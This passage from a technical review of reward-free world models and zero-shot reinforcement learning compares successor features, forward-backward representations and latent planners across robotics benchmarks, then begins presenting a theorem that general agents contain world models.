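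Trade-offs are even harder to express in a goal image. Someone who wants a drawer opened quickly but without much force has to specify how many extra seconds a gentler pull is worth. A reward function does this with weights on time and force, which an image can't include.

A goal image can also specify more than the user wants. In Push-T, the agent succeeds only if both the block and the pusher match the goal image. A user may want a robot arm to open a drawer without caring where the arm ends up, but a photograph of the open drawer specifies the positions of both the arm and any block in the scene.

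An instruction avoids this last problem because it can specify only the drawer. The Grounded World Model also scores a whole predicted clip, so a word like "slowly" could in principle affect its choice. But Li, Feng and colleagues tested only for the right object or place. A similarity score between a sentence and a video also has no units for weighing speed against force.

These limits come from how the user specifies the task, and the same reward-free dynamics model could support other objectives. For example, a planner could penalize every predicted step near the laptop. Someone would then have to write that penalty function or label recordings to train a predictor of it, work that goal images were meant to avoid.

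## Controlled comparisons with zero-shot policies that do not plan

Zero-shot policy methods turn a new reward into a short list of numbers that selects one of the policies they learned in advance, so they don't have to search for actions while acting. They can also handle trade-offs that a goal image can't express. They can learn from the same reward-free recordings as a world model, so researchers can compare the two approaches on equal data.

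### Successor features

Most of these methods build on successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2016. A designer or a separate network first chooses some features $\varphi(s)$ of the state. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals of those features that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \varphi(s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a,\, \pi\right]$$

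If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s) = \varphi(s)^\top w$, then applying the same weights to the feature totals gives the action's value, $\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$.

Suppose the first feature is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise, the second is the force on the handle, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A quick pull opens the drawer in one step with a force of 5. A gentle pull takes three steps with a force of 1 at each step. The weights $w$ represent how much the owner cares about each feature.

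| Policy | Total for "open" | Total for force | Value with weights (1, −0.1) | Value with weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pull | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Gentle pull | 8.1 | 2.71 | 7.83 | 5.39 |

The quick pull is better for an owner who hardly minds force, and the gentle pull is better for one who minds it more. Comparing the policies takes two multiplications and an addition for each, with no new simulation. But no weights can reward lifting the block, because neither feature depends on whether the block is lifted.

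Current methods train one network to predict $\psi(s,a,w)$ for any weights $w$, along with a policy $\pi_w$ that picks the action with the highest $\psi(s,a,w)^\top w$, rather than storing a list of policies. They find the weights for a new reward by linear regression of reward labels on the features. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 labelled states for each walking or running task, the number in ten Control Suite episodes. They define such a test as few-shot without planning, and count it as truly zero-shot only if the reward is given as an explicit function.

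### Forward-backward representations and the rewards they miss

Successor features are only as good as the chosen features $\varphi$. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced forward-backward (FB) representations, which learn the features and their long-run totals together. They start from the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s')$, the discounted number of times the agent visits state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. Multiplying the visits to each state by its reward and summing gives the policy's value for any reward function. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) therefore calls the successor measure a sufficient statistic for all tasks.

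A full table of visits would be far too large, so FB approximates it with two networks:

$$M^{\pi_w}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,w)^\top B(s')\, \rho(s')$$

The forward network $F$ summarizes where the agent will go, the backward network $B$ summarizes how it can get to $s'$, and $\rho(s')$ is the share of $s'$ in the recordings. The task vector for a new reward is an average over labelled states:

$$w_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[r(s)\, B(s)\right]$$

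The agent multiplies $B(s)$ by the reward label of each state and averages the results to get the task vector $w_r$. In each state, it then takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,w_r)^\top w_r$. To reach a single goal state $g$, it can use $B(g)$ as the task vector.

If the approximation were exact, this would give the best policy for every possible reward, but exactness in a continuous environment would require infinitely many dimensions. Touati and colleagues used 50 for most tasks, which limits the guarantee to rewards that are linear combinations of 50 learned features.

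A policy can be optimal even when the true reward is not a linear combination of the agent's features. For example, an agent on a clock face can move one hour forward or back, and its two features are the cosine and sine of its angle from 12. Touati and colleagues point out that two such features are enough to reach any position on a ring. For a reward at 12 o'clock, regression gives the weights (1/6, 0). The agent then acts as if the reward fell off smoothly on both sides of 12, so it takes the shorter way round, which is the best policy.

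Now suppose both 12 and 6 o'clock are rewarded. Their features, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), cancel, so the weights are (0, 0) and the agent has no reason to prefer any action. Adding the cosine and sine of twice the angle as features would solve the problem, since the cosine of twice the angle peaks at both positions.

An accurate description of the state can still make bad features. In a maze, the coordinates $x$ and $y$ give the agent's exact position, but every weighted sum of them is highest at an edge or corner. Touati and colleagues found that successor features built on the coordinates couldn't solve goal-reaching tasks in the middle of the maze or elsewhere.

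The comparison covered FB and ten choices of $\varphi$ on 13 tasks. On average, FB reached 81% of the score of TD3, which trained on the same recordings with the task's reward labels. The next best method, whose features describe which states are connected in the recordings, reached 74%. Features learned by predicting the next state or next latent state gave inconsistent results.

### Knowledge of the dynamics without a simulator

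Touati and colleagues place these methods between model-free and model-based learning. Like a world model, the methods separate the dynamics from the reward. With $\gamma = 0$, the successor measure is the distribution over next states that a world model learns. With a higher $\gamma$, it describes the long-run results of following a particular policy.

An agent with FB can therefore estimate how often $\pi_w$ will bring it to the drawer, but it can't predict the result of five chosen actions in a row or generate a trajectory for somebody to inspect.

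The network also doesn't chain predictions together when it acts, so errors don't compound step by step at test time as the simulation lemma describes. But they can accumulate during training. The network learns from single recorded steps by combining the real next state with its own estimate of what follows, so a bad estimate in one state can spread to others. It also has more to learn than a world model, because the long-run future differs for every policy.

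There is still a good reason to compress long-run transitions instead of single steps. In a physical system, the next state is almost the same as the current one, so a table of one-step transitions has nearly all its weight on the diagonal. A product of two small networks' outputs approximates such a table badly. Touati and colleagues argue that over longer periods the fine differences fade and a compact approximation becomes reasonable.

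### Six methods and 23 sets of recordings

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with planning. It tests six methods on 23 reward-free datasets, all from simulated navigation with a point-like agent. Four of the methods (GCIQL, HIQL, CRL and GCBC) train a policy that takes a goal as input. The fifth, HILP (2024), is a zero-shot policy method that learns a latent space where distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and a policy that can move in any direction through that space.

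The sixth method is their own latent planner, PLDM. It learns to predict latent states from actions without reconstructing images, and extra losses prevent collapse. To act, it samples 500 action sequences and favours those whose predicted latent states stay close to the goal's throughout the plan.

In the first environment, a wall with one door divides a 64 by 64 pixel image into two rooms. The agent has 200 steps to reach a goal in the other room. Each method trained on 3 million recorded transitions. About 35% of trajectories in the good data passed through the door, while none did in a second dataset.

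| Method | Success with good data | Success with no trajectories through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |

PLDM was the worst method on good data. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a dynamics model gains less from skilful trajectories than a policy does, because the model doesn't learn to imitate them. When the data had no trajectories through the door, PLDM came second, far behind HILP. The goal-conditioned methods train on pairs of states from the same trajectory, so they had never trained on a goal in the other room.

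The ranking changed with less data. With only a few thousand transitions, PLDM still succeeded in almost half of the trials, more than any other method, while HILP needed more data than the other policies. PLDM and HILP performed best on recordings of random movement, in which the agent rarely got more than about 10 pixels from where it had been. Such recordings contain little information about how to reach a distant goal, but each step still shows the effect of an action.

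Sobal and colleagues then changed the task without retraining. Another agent chased the controlled one along the shortest path, and the controlled agent had to stay at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. For PLDM, they reversed the sign of the planning cost, so that the planner maximized latent distance from the chaser. For HILP, they reversed the direction of movement in latent space. PLDM escaped more often and kept a larger distance. This is the study's only test of a new kind of objective, and it suits a planner well, because a planner can predict that heading directly away from the pursuer may lead into a corner and turn earlier. The goal-conditioned methods could not be tested on this task because they only accept goals to reach.

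The last test used small mazes on a 4 by 4 grid, which the agent saw from above. Sobal and colleagues recorded a million random transitions in 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, then tested the agents on 40 new ones. PLDM generalized to new mazes even after training on only five, while the other methods failed. The gap widened as the test mazes differed from the training mazes in more grid cells. Every method succeeded in at least 97% of trials when it trained and tested on one maze, so the task itself wasn't too hard for the policies.

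A likely explanation is that a policy has to learn a whole route, which one new wall can make useless. A one-step model only has to learn that the agent stops at walls, and the planner finds the route. PLDM's network also made this rule easy to learn, because its latent state kept the layout of the image and its convolutional layers applied the same calculation at every position. The result may therefore depend on this architecture as well as planning.

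### Latent prediction without planning

*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) also does no planning, although it trains on latent prediction. It trains a network to predict the latent states that each of many policies will visit over the long run. The network's output approximates the policy's successor features, so a new reward again needs only a regression. One encoder represents the state for control, and another supplies the features that define rewards. For example, a robot in a building needs its joint angles to walk, but a reward for reaching a destination depends mainly on its location.

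*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method even closer to an ordinary world model. The method, RLDP, learns to predict latent states five steps ahead from a sequence of actions. It then keeps the encoder, whose outputs serve as $\varphi$, and trains successor features and policies on top of it. The agent does not use the dynamics network when it acts.

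With latent prediction alone, the features of different states grew more alike during training, although they didn't collapse completely. This shrinks the range of rewards the features can express. Jajoo and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the features uncorrelated, and scores rose.

Bagatella and colleagues compared these methods on 65 tasks. The Control Suite tasks had reward functions and recordings with broad coverage. The tasks from OGBench, a collection of navigation and manipulation problems, required the agent to reach goals after learning from narrower recordings. In the table, "measurements" means numbers such as joint readings and positions.

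| Method | Rewards, from measurements (out of 1,000) | Rewards, from images (out of 1,000) | Goals, from measurements | Goals, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HILP | 620 | 391 | 38.0% | 32.6% |
| FB | 648 | 456 | 39.0% | 39.9% |
| RLDP | 610 | 526 | 27.1% | 39.1% |
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 629 | 38.0% | 41.3% |

TD-JEPA's clear advantage is on reward tasks with images. Its score was 32 points lower with images than with measurements, while FB's was 192 points lower. On the same image tasks, a version with features from one-step latent prediction scored 514, so predicting the long run helped a good deal. The goal averages hide large differences between tasks. From measurements, HILP moved a single cube to its goal in 74% of trials, compared with 34% for TD-JEPA. In one of the large mazes, FB succeeded in 50% of trials and HILP in 12%. With two cubes, HILP had the highest success rate, at 20%.

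The methods scored closer together in Jajoo and colleagues' own tests. Across 16 Control Suite tasks with measurements and 512 features, RLDP averaged 586, FB 576, and PSM, another method based on successor measures, 580. An untrained encoder averaged 170. FB was much better at making the walker flip (977 against 493), while RLDP was better at making the four-legged robot jump (733 against 567).

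They also argue that RLDP is safer with narrow recordings because its encoder never has to learn from unrecorded actions proposed by a policy. RLDP beat the other methods on five of six narrow datasets, but each test used the reward that came with the dataset, so this is weak evidence about new tasks. On OGBench's narrow recordings, RLDP did much worse than FB from measurements and about as well from images.

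### Getting more out of the same policies

Work from 2026 suggests that these methods often fail for reasons other than poor knowledge of the dynamics. One is the choice of practice tasks. Most methods draw task vectors at random from all directions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) showed that in a space with many dimensions, most random directions reward nothing the body can do. All policies then get about the same reward, so the agent can't learn which is better. With 750 or 1,000 dimensions, the usual methods almost completely failed on the cheetah and walker.

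This creates a dilemma, because more dimensions should let the features express more rewards. Bendib and colleagues instead drew practice tasks from the recordings. They added up the features along a stretch of a trajectory and used the sum as a task vector. Zero-shot scores rose by 20% on average and stayed fairly stable as the number of dimensions grew. The method can't help with rewards outside the span of the features, and it may neglect feasible movements that are rare in the data.

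The agent may also fail to select a good policy that exists in the family. FB's task vector is an average over the recordings, so densely covered regions dominate it even if the reward depends on a sparsely covered one. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin et al., 2026) starts from FB's vector and improves it by gradient ascent. At each step, it uses the FB networks to estimate which recorded states the candidate policy would visit, and gives those states more weight. This raised FB's average score on 16 Control Suite tasks from 593 to 627 without retraining the networks. On eight goal-reaching datasets from OGBench, the average success rate rose only from 45% to 47%.

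In the same Control Suite comparison, TD-JEPA averaged 553, below FB, whereas Bagatella and colleagues found that TD-JEPA scored higher than FB. Differences of a few dozen points between these methods are therefore probably due as much to tuning as to the methods themselves.

Other researchers have changed how FB is trained or which objectives it handles. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) learns to predict only where the recorded behaviour leads, then derives policies for new rewards from those predictions. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) adds objectives that aren't sums of rewards over time. The method must search through the policies at test time, and its guarantee of recovering any policy requires infinitely many dimensions.

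### When planning is worth its cost

Planning is much slower than running a policy directly. In the two-room environment, PLDM took 13.44 seconds per 200-step episode (about 67 milliseconds per step), compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL (about 0.6 milliseconds per step). Sobal and colleagues expect HILP to take the same time as GCIQL because their policies have the same architecture. A slow-moving robot could tolerate PLDM's delay, but hardly the 53 seconds that DINO-WM needs for a plan.

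Newer planners are faster. *FIRM-WM* (2026) divides its latent state into a part that the planner compares with the goal image and a part that tracks motion. It cut planning time by a factor of 2 to 12 on three tasks and succeeded in 99% of trials on a two-room task, compared with 89% for LeWorldModel. PLDM's weak result on good data therefore does not reflect an inherent limit of latent planning.

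Zero-shot policies are faster but need more preparation. They require thousands of labelled states for a general reward, and policies for the whole family of tasks must be trained beforehand. A planner doesn't need those policies, though fitting its reward predictor also takes labels. *ABI* (2026) falls between the two approaches. It learns a reward-free representation without training a policy for each task vector, then uses it to choose among or adjust the actions that existing policies propose.

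For a fixed environment with plentiful recordings, these results favour a zero-shot policy, especially if the agent has to react quickly. They favour planning when data are scarce or when the layout will change in a way that shows up in the model's input. This evidence comes mostly from goal-reaching tasks. Sobal and colleagues didn't test rewards for speed or for a particular way of moving, and Bagatella and colleagues didn't include a planner. None of these studies trained a latent planner and an FB agent on the same recordings of a walker and compared them on running.

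Evidence from policies that do not plan also supports planning under changed dynamics. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) found that FB could not produce reasonable policies when the dynamics varied, because its policies for different dynamics interfered with one another. They added a network that infers the current dynamics from recent experience and gave each kind of dynamics its own region of the task-vector space. The modified method achieved up to twice the returns of the other methods they tested.

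A one-step model doesn't automatically handle such changes either. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained two model-based agents in one room of a four-room environment and tested their predictions in the other rooms without updates. The models transferred much better when the agent observed distances than when it observed its position. The rule "the agent stops when the wall is one step away" works in any room, but "the agent stops at column 7" is true only where column 7 has a wall.

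## Tests with changed layouts, objects and robots

Moving a robot arm to another desk usually changes the layout, the objects and the task at once. Earlier results on how well world models handle such changes are mixed. Walker and colleagues' agents gained little from exploration when the Meta-World objects were new, while Sobal and colleagues' latent planner solved new mazes after training on only five. When an agent fails such a test, the score alone doesn't show whether its model predicted the wrong movements or the reward that guided it was wrong. Several recent experiments changed one of these while holding the other fixed.

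### Choosing which environments to learn from

In *Learning General World Models in a Handful of Reward-Free Deployments* (2022), Xu, Parker-Holder and colleagues studied how to collect varied data when the exploring agents can be updated only a few times. Their method, CASCADE, ran a population of explorers between updates and rewarded them for taking different trajectories from one another. The resulting agents transferred zero-shot to new tasks in Atari games, grid worlds and the Control Suite. Like Plan2Explore, CASCADE selected the explorers' actions but not their environments.

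WAKER, the method in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, also chooses the environment. Suppose that a parameter $\theta$ sets the steepness of the ground under a walking robot. For a reward $R$, the agent later uses the policy $\hat\pi_{\theta,R}$ that looks best in its world model. Its regret is the value it gives up compared with the best possible policy:

$$\text{regret}(\theta, R) = V^*_{\theta,R} - V_{\theta,R}(\hat\pi_{\theta,R})$$

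The aim is minimax regret, which means making the largest regret over all environments and all rewards as small as possible. Nobody can compute this during exploration, because the rewards don't exist yet. The proof gets around the problem in two steps. It first applies the simulation lemma twice, to the truly best policy and to the model's favourite. The regret then depends on the model's average error along the paths of these two policies. Both paths depend on the reward, so the second step replaces them with the path of an explorer that seeks out the largest average error. No policy for any reward can do worse than that, so

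$$\max_{\theta,R}\, \text{regret}(\theta, R) \le \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \max_\theta\, e_\theta$$

where $e_\theta$ is the explorer's average total-variation error in environment $\theta$. The reward has disappeared from the right-hand side, and only the worst environment counts. A model that is perfect on 99 terrains and poor on the hundredth has the same bound as one that is poor on all of them. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a worst error of 0.001, the bound is 39.6 on a scale where values run from 0 to 100. The argument also assumes that the latent state keeps everything any reward might depend on, which the lamp example showed is not automatic.

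WAKER estimates $e_\theta$ from the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, as Plan2Explore does. It picks an environment at random for one episode in five on average. Otherwise it chooses each environment with probability proportional to $\exp(\delta_\theta/\eta)$, where $\delta_\theta$ is the environment's estimated error and a lower $\eta$ favours high-error environments more strongly. A curiosity-driven agent explores the chosen environment, the world model trains on the new data, and WAKER updates the error estimates using imagined trajectories.

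The tests used DreamerV2's world model with camera images. In two domains, a walker or a one-legged hopper moved over uneven ground. In the other two, a point-like agent or a small car pushed coloured blocks to target areas. The tests were zero-shot, as in Plan2Explore's main experiment. Within the training range, each score is the average of the worst 10 results from 100 random environments. Scores for environments outside that range are averages over all the tasks.

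| Test | WAKER | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Within range: point agent sorts blocks | 0.711 | 0.397 |
| Within range: car sorts blocks | 0.894 | 0.665 |
| Within range: walker walks | 818 | 749 |
| Within range: hopper hops | 342 | 279 |
| Within range: hopper stands | 640 | 662 |
| Outside: point agent, one extra block | 0.530 | 0.329 |
| Outside: car, one extra block | 0.767 | 0.598 |
| Outside: walker, steeper ground | 660 | 603 |
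| Outside: hopper, steeper ground | 322 | 260 |

Both agents explored in the same way and received the same reward functions, so the choice of environments explains the difference. That choice made the model's image predictions more accurate on the worst 10% of trajectories, which suggests that better learned dynamics were at least part of the cause. The reward predictors learned from the same data and may have improved too.

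Training only on the most complex environment lowered the car's score for sorting blocks to 0.041, because the model also has to be accurate in easier environments. Choosing environments well did not replace exploration, since the point agent scored 0.007 at sorting when it acted randomly. WAKER did not always help outside the training range, and on stairs the hopper did no better with it than with uniform sampling. All these tests were in simulation, and the designers chose in advance what could vary.

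### Pooling data from several robots

WAKER varies the surroundings but keeps the same body. Combining recordings from different robots is harder, because each command is a list of numbers, and the same list may move a leg on one robot and close a gripper on another. Zhao and colleagues padded the shorter lists with zeros so that one network could accept commands for several bodies. In their simulated tests, agents with a fully fine-tuned world model did much better than agents trained from scratch.

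This is only weak evidence of transfer between robots, because every test body also appeared in the pretraining data and the Meta-World arm had a separate world model. The comparison also can't show whether recordings of one body helped with another. More varied pretraining data didn't guarantee faster learning. Zhao and colleagues cite results for iVideoGPT, a video world model pretrained on varied manipulation data, which did only slightly better than agents trained from scratch.

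In a separate experiment, the same four-legged robot learned to stand, walk, run, jump, roll and roll fast, one after another, with 300,000 steps for each task. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with PackNet, which protects the parts of the policy network that earlier tasks used. PackNet reached 20% to 60% of their method's returns. Their agent could reuse its past experience as well as its world model, so the advantage doesn't come from the dynamics alone.

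Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling*, pooled more than 2.1 million trajectories from over 20 robot bodies. They represented actions as seven numbers for each of two arms, with zeros for the second arm when a robot had only one. They pretrained a model with 2.5 billion parameters to predict video from actions, then fine-tuned it either as a simulator or as a policy, using data that included 2,000 trajectories from a real two-armed robot. This pretraining transferred better than pretraining on video with text descriptions. Because fine-tuning changed the weights for each use, the result shows that pretraining gives a good starting point, but not how well the pretrained model would predict without fine-tuning.

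### Practising in a frozen model

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a frozen world model more directly in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*. Their method, RAW-Dream, improves a vision-language-action policy using practice in a video world model trained without data from the test tasks. The policy first learns from one or three demonstrations of each task. It then makes eight imagined attempts from the same starting image, and a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, classifies each predicted video as a success or failure. Training updates only the policy, making the actions from successful attempts more likely.

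The simulated tests used LIBERO, a collection of robot-arm tasks. To train the world model, Wang and colleagues recorded a policy that had learned 90 of the tasks, with random noise added to its actions. These recordings had no reward labels but were less aimless than real play. The tests used four other groups of ten tasks each, with new arrangements, new objects, new goals or longer sequences. The table gives success rates in percent. "Episodes" counts all the demonstrations and other recordings from the test group.

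| Training | Episodes | Arrangements | Objects | Goals | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per task | 10 | 54.6 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 20.2 |
| Practice in the frozen model | 10 | 65.8 | 47.2 | 60.2 | 35.8 |
| The same, but the model also trained on the demonstrations | 10 | 73.2 | 60.2 | 58.4 | 36.6 |
| The same as row 2, but with the model fine-tuned on 500 further episodes | 510 | 82.0 | 79.8 | 63.4 | 38.6 |
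| Practice in the simulator with true rewards | 2,570 | 68.8 | 78.8 | 65.2 | 22.4 |

Practice in the frozen model raised the average success rate from 43.4% to 52.3%, compared with 47.9% for practice in the simulator with about 500 episodes and true rewards.

With new objects, the frozen model was almost useless, clearly because of its dynamics. Its predicted videos were much further from the real ones than for any other group. Fine-tuning the model while keeping the same judge raised success from 47.2% to 79.8%. Changing the judge made far less difference. Without RAW-Dream's check for unreliable predictions, success was 46.0% with Qwen3-VL and 50.0% with Robometer, a judge whose training data included these tasks. In the unchecked runs with Qwen3-VL, success reached 53.2% halfway through training and then fell, as one would expect if the policy had begun to exploit the model's errors.

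With new goals, the judge recognized only about a quarter of the successes when Wang and colleagues tested it on simulator recordings whose outcomes they knew. Better dynamics raised success only from 60.2% to 63.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the judge, but it can't be the whole explanation, because success reached only 65.2% even after practice in the simulator with true rewards.

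The clearest failure of an external reward came from a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained to judge success, using the ten demonstrations for each group. They kept the same frozen world model and switched off the reliability check. Average success fell from 43.4% to 31.7% with this classifier but rose to 49.4% with Qwen3-VL as the judge. The classifier had learned what expert videos look like, but this was not enough to judge the policy's clumsier attempts.

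The video model sometimes showed an object back in its original position after the arm had moved it, which could mislead even a good judge. RAW-Dream therefore replays every apparently successful action sequence with different random noise in the video generator. If the judge classifies the second video as a failure, the attempt doesn't count. This check raised the average success rate from 49.4% to 52.3%, with the largest gain on long tasks, where errors have the most time to build up. The check can't catch a mistake that the video model makes every time.

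Wang and colleagues then tested RAW-Dream on a real AgileX arm. They pretrained the world model on public robot data, fine-tuned it on about four hours of play, in which a person moved objects around by remote control without a set task, and then froze it. With three demonstrations per task as a starting point, practice inside the model raised successes from 60 to 86 in 120 trials. Putting a spoon in a bowl improved from 11 to 20 successes out of 30, and stacking a block from 12 to 15, a difference that could easily be chance. The layouts were new, but the play data may have included similar movements. Wang and colleagues didn't test how much a few more demonstrations would have improved the policy, although collecting them would have been the simplest alternative.

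### When planning needs less data than imitation

RAW-Dream still needs a person to demonstrate each task. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) asked when exploration is a better use of robot time than demonstrations. In their theoretical setting, all tasks share one finite environment and differ only in reward. A planner explores, estimates the dynamics and receives each task's reward, while an imitator learns from expert demonstrations.

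Every transition the planner records is useful for all the tasks, because the dynamics are the same. A demonstration shows the right action for only one task, so an imitator with $K$ demonstrations and $C$ tasks has about $K/C$ for each. With $S$ states and $H$ steps per episode, the imitator needs at least about $HSC/\epsilon$ demonstrations in the worst case to come within $\epsilon$ of the best value on average. The planner's requirement, such as the $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes of Jin and colleagues' algorithm with $A$ actions, doesn't depend on $C$. The two amounts are equal when

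$$C = \frac{H^4 S A}{\epsilon}$$

Zhang and colleagues give this threshold, which is very high. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\epsilon = 1$, planning is guaranteed to need fewer episodes only beyond 4 million tasks. The sharper exploration bound described earlier would reduce this to 40,000. The theory explains why planning can scale better across tasks, but it doesn't predict an advantage on just a few. The advantage also depends on the planner being given the rewards. If it must learn each task's reward separately, it has the same problem as the imitator.

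For a second theorem, Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which the dynamics and rewards follow simple formulas, but the best action switches back and forth many times as the task varies. A policy built from a simple formula can't represent all these switches, however many demonstrations it is trained on. A planner avoids the problem by computing the best action again for each task.

The robot system World Action Planner uses Gemini 3.0 Flash, a vision-language model, to propose a movement. The world model predicts a video of the result, and Gemini checks it for problems such as a collision and corrects the target position. The system then predicts the results of several nearby alternatives, and Gemini chooses the best. The world model receives each action as a rendered picture of the robot's pose, as the Grounded World Model does, so it doesn't have to learn how a list of motor commands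 moves the arm.

The tests covered pairs of familiar tasks performed in sequence, familiar tasks with the objects moved, and new tasks without demonstrations. The imitation baseline was $\pi_{0.5}$, a leading vision-language-action model. DreamSteer uses a world model to choose among actions that $\pi_{0.5}$ proposes. The most informative baseline was World Action Planner without the imagined videos. The table gives success rates in percent.

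| Agent | Task sequences | Moved objects | New tasks | New tasks, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 9.6 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| DreamSteer | 20.0 | 10.7 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| Planner without imagination | 42.0 | 37.7 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| World Action Planner | 72.0 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 |

The imitation policy often reached for the place where an object had been during training. In task sequences, it finished the first task and then almost stopped moving, because no demonstration showed how to get from the end of one task to the start of the next. Much of the gap between $\pi_{0.5}$ and World Action Planner comes from Gemini's ability to locate objects and propose movements. The world model and the search through its predictions account for the difference between the last two rows, which is at least 30 points in every test.

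The tests differed in how much the dynamics had to transfer. For task sequences, the world model trained only on the separate tasks, and for moved objects, only on the original layouts. For new tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained it on 50 exploratory trajectories from the test environment, so this transfer was not zero-shot. On the real Franka arm, which had to put a can in a basket, they fine-tuned the model on ten failed attempts, and it could then predict successful placements. World Action Planner succeeded in 26 of 40 trials, compared with 4 of 40 without imagination.

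Zhang and colleagues also separate the possible sources of error in a single planning step. If $a^*$ is the best movement and $\hat a$ the chosen one, the loss in value is at most about

$$h N^{-1/d} + \left[\epsilon_{\text{proposal}} - \text{reach}\right]_+ + \epsilon_{\text{correction}} + \epsilon_{\text{model}} + \epsilon_{\text{ranking}}$$

The first term is the gap between the $N$ alternatives, which are spread over a region of size $h$ with $d$ dimensions. The second is positive only when the initial proposal is too far off for the search to correct. The last three come from Gemini's correction, the world model's predictions and Gemini's final ranking. Trying more alternatives reduces only the first term.

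To check the world model's part in this, they had Gemini choose the best movement from the predicted videos and again from videos of what happened in the simulator. The two choices matched in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of test, but in only 44% to 64% with a world model that received actions as lists of numbers. Gemini was the judge throughout, so these differences come from the predictions. But matching choices don't show that Gemini chose well, because it could make the same mistake with both sets of videos.

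Poor search can make a planner fail even with perfect dynamics and a good judge. Zhang and colleagues gave an earlier planner, VLMPC, the simulator's true outcomes in place of a world model's predictions, with Gemini as the judge. With 16 candidate movements per step, it succeeded in 46% of task sequences, 50% of trials with moved objects and 76% of trials on new tasks. World Action Planner, with six candidates and imperfect predictions, did better on the first two and about as well on the third.

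### Keeping the reward after damage

When a robot is damaged, its dynamics change but its task stays the same. A rover on Mars can't easily measure its reward, because it has no external cameras to track its position. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) tested whether a robot could keep its old reward predictor and relearn only how its body moves.

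Researchers trained DreamerV3 for 20 million simulated steps on each of three tasks, varying gravity, friction and other physical properties. They then damaged the robots by locking one of a rover's wheels, disabling three of a spacecraft's 12 thrusters, and bending the mount of an arm's electric screwdriver by 15 degrees. They kept the encoder, decoder and reward predictor frozen. For 60 minutes of simulated time, the agent updated its latent dynamics from new experience and retrained its policy on imagined trajectories, using rewards from the frozen predictor.

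The original policies failed badly on all three damaged robots. Agents that adapted without the true reward quickly recovered some performance, but it then became unstable and declined, especially with the spacecraft and the screwdriver. Agents that received the true reward while adapting performed almost as well as agents retrained from scratch. Both groups of adapting agents faced the same damage, so the missing reward information must account for most of the difference between them.

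Orsula and colleagues think that updating the dynamics gradually moved the latent states away from those on which the reward predictor had trained. Dreamer's design makes this likely, because its reward predictor takes the recurrent state $h_t$ as an input, and $h_t$ comes from one of the networks that the agent was updating. Freezing the predictor therefore doesn't keep the reward it assigns to a given situation constant. A change in the dynamics model can cause what looks like a reward error, even if the predictor was accurate before the damage.

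*RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this kind of drift by writing the dynamics as explicit rules. A language model writes the rules based on an ordinary version of Crafter, in terms of roles that objects can play, such as a source of material. In a new version, cows may attack the player or stone may yield diamonds. The rules stay fixed, and the agent infers from experience which object plays which role. If an object yields coal instead of the predicted wood, the agent first changes what that object yields. It reconsiders the object's role only if no such change can explain the result.

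Xiao and colleagues found that RoleWorld transferred well to worlds where familiar objects behaved very differently. They gave several other methods five episodes to learn in each new world before the test, while RoleWorld had learned only in the ordinary world. But the agent received text descriptions of nearby objects, so it did not have to recognize them in images. RoleWorld can also handle only changes that its existing roles can express, so an object with an entirely new function would require new rules.

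## Do general agents keep models that can be retargeted?

RoleWorld's rules are separate from the agent's goal, so a planner could use them for a different goal. Many agents that follow a wide range of instructions have no such component. They go straight from an observation and an instruction to an action, and may never explicitly predict what happens next. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions such an agent must still have learned its environment's dynamics, and that an outsider can work them out from the agent's choices alone.

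### Reading the dynamics off an agent's choices

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. It also assumes that the dynamics never change, that the agent observes the state fully, and that it can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals chain simple ones in a fixed order or let the agent choose between chains, and the depth $n$ is the number of simple goals in the longest chain. For example, "Lift the block, then open the drawer, or else press the button" has a depth of 2.

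The agent doesn't have to be optimal. For every goal of depth up to $n$, it only has to satisfy

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_\pi P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

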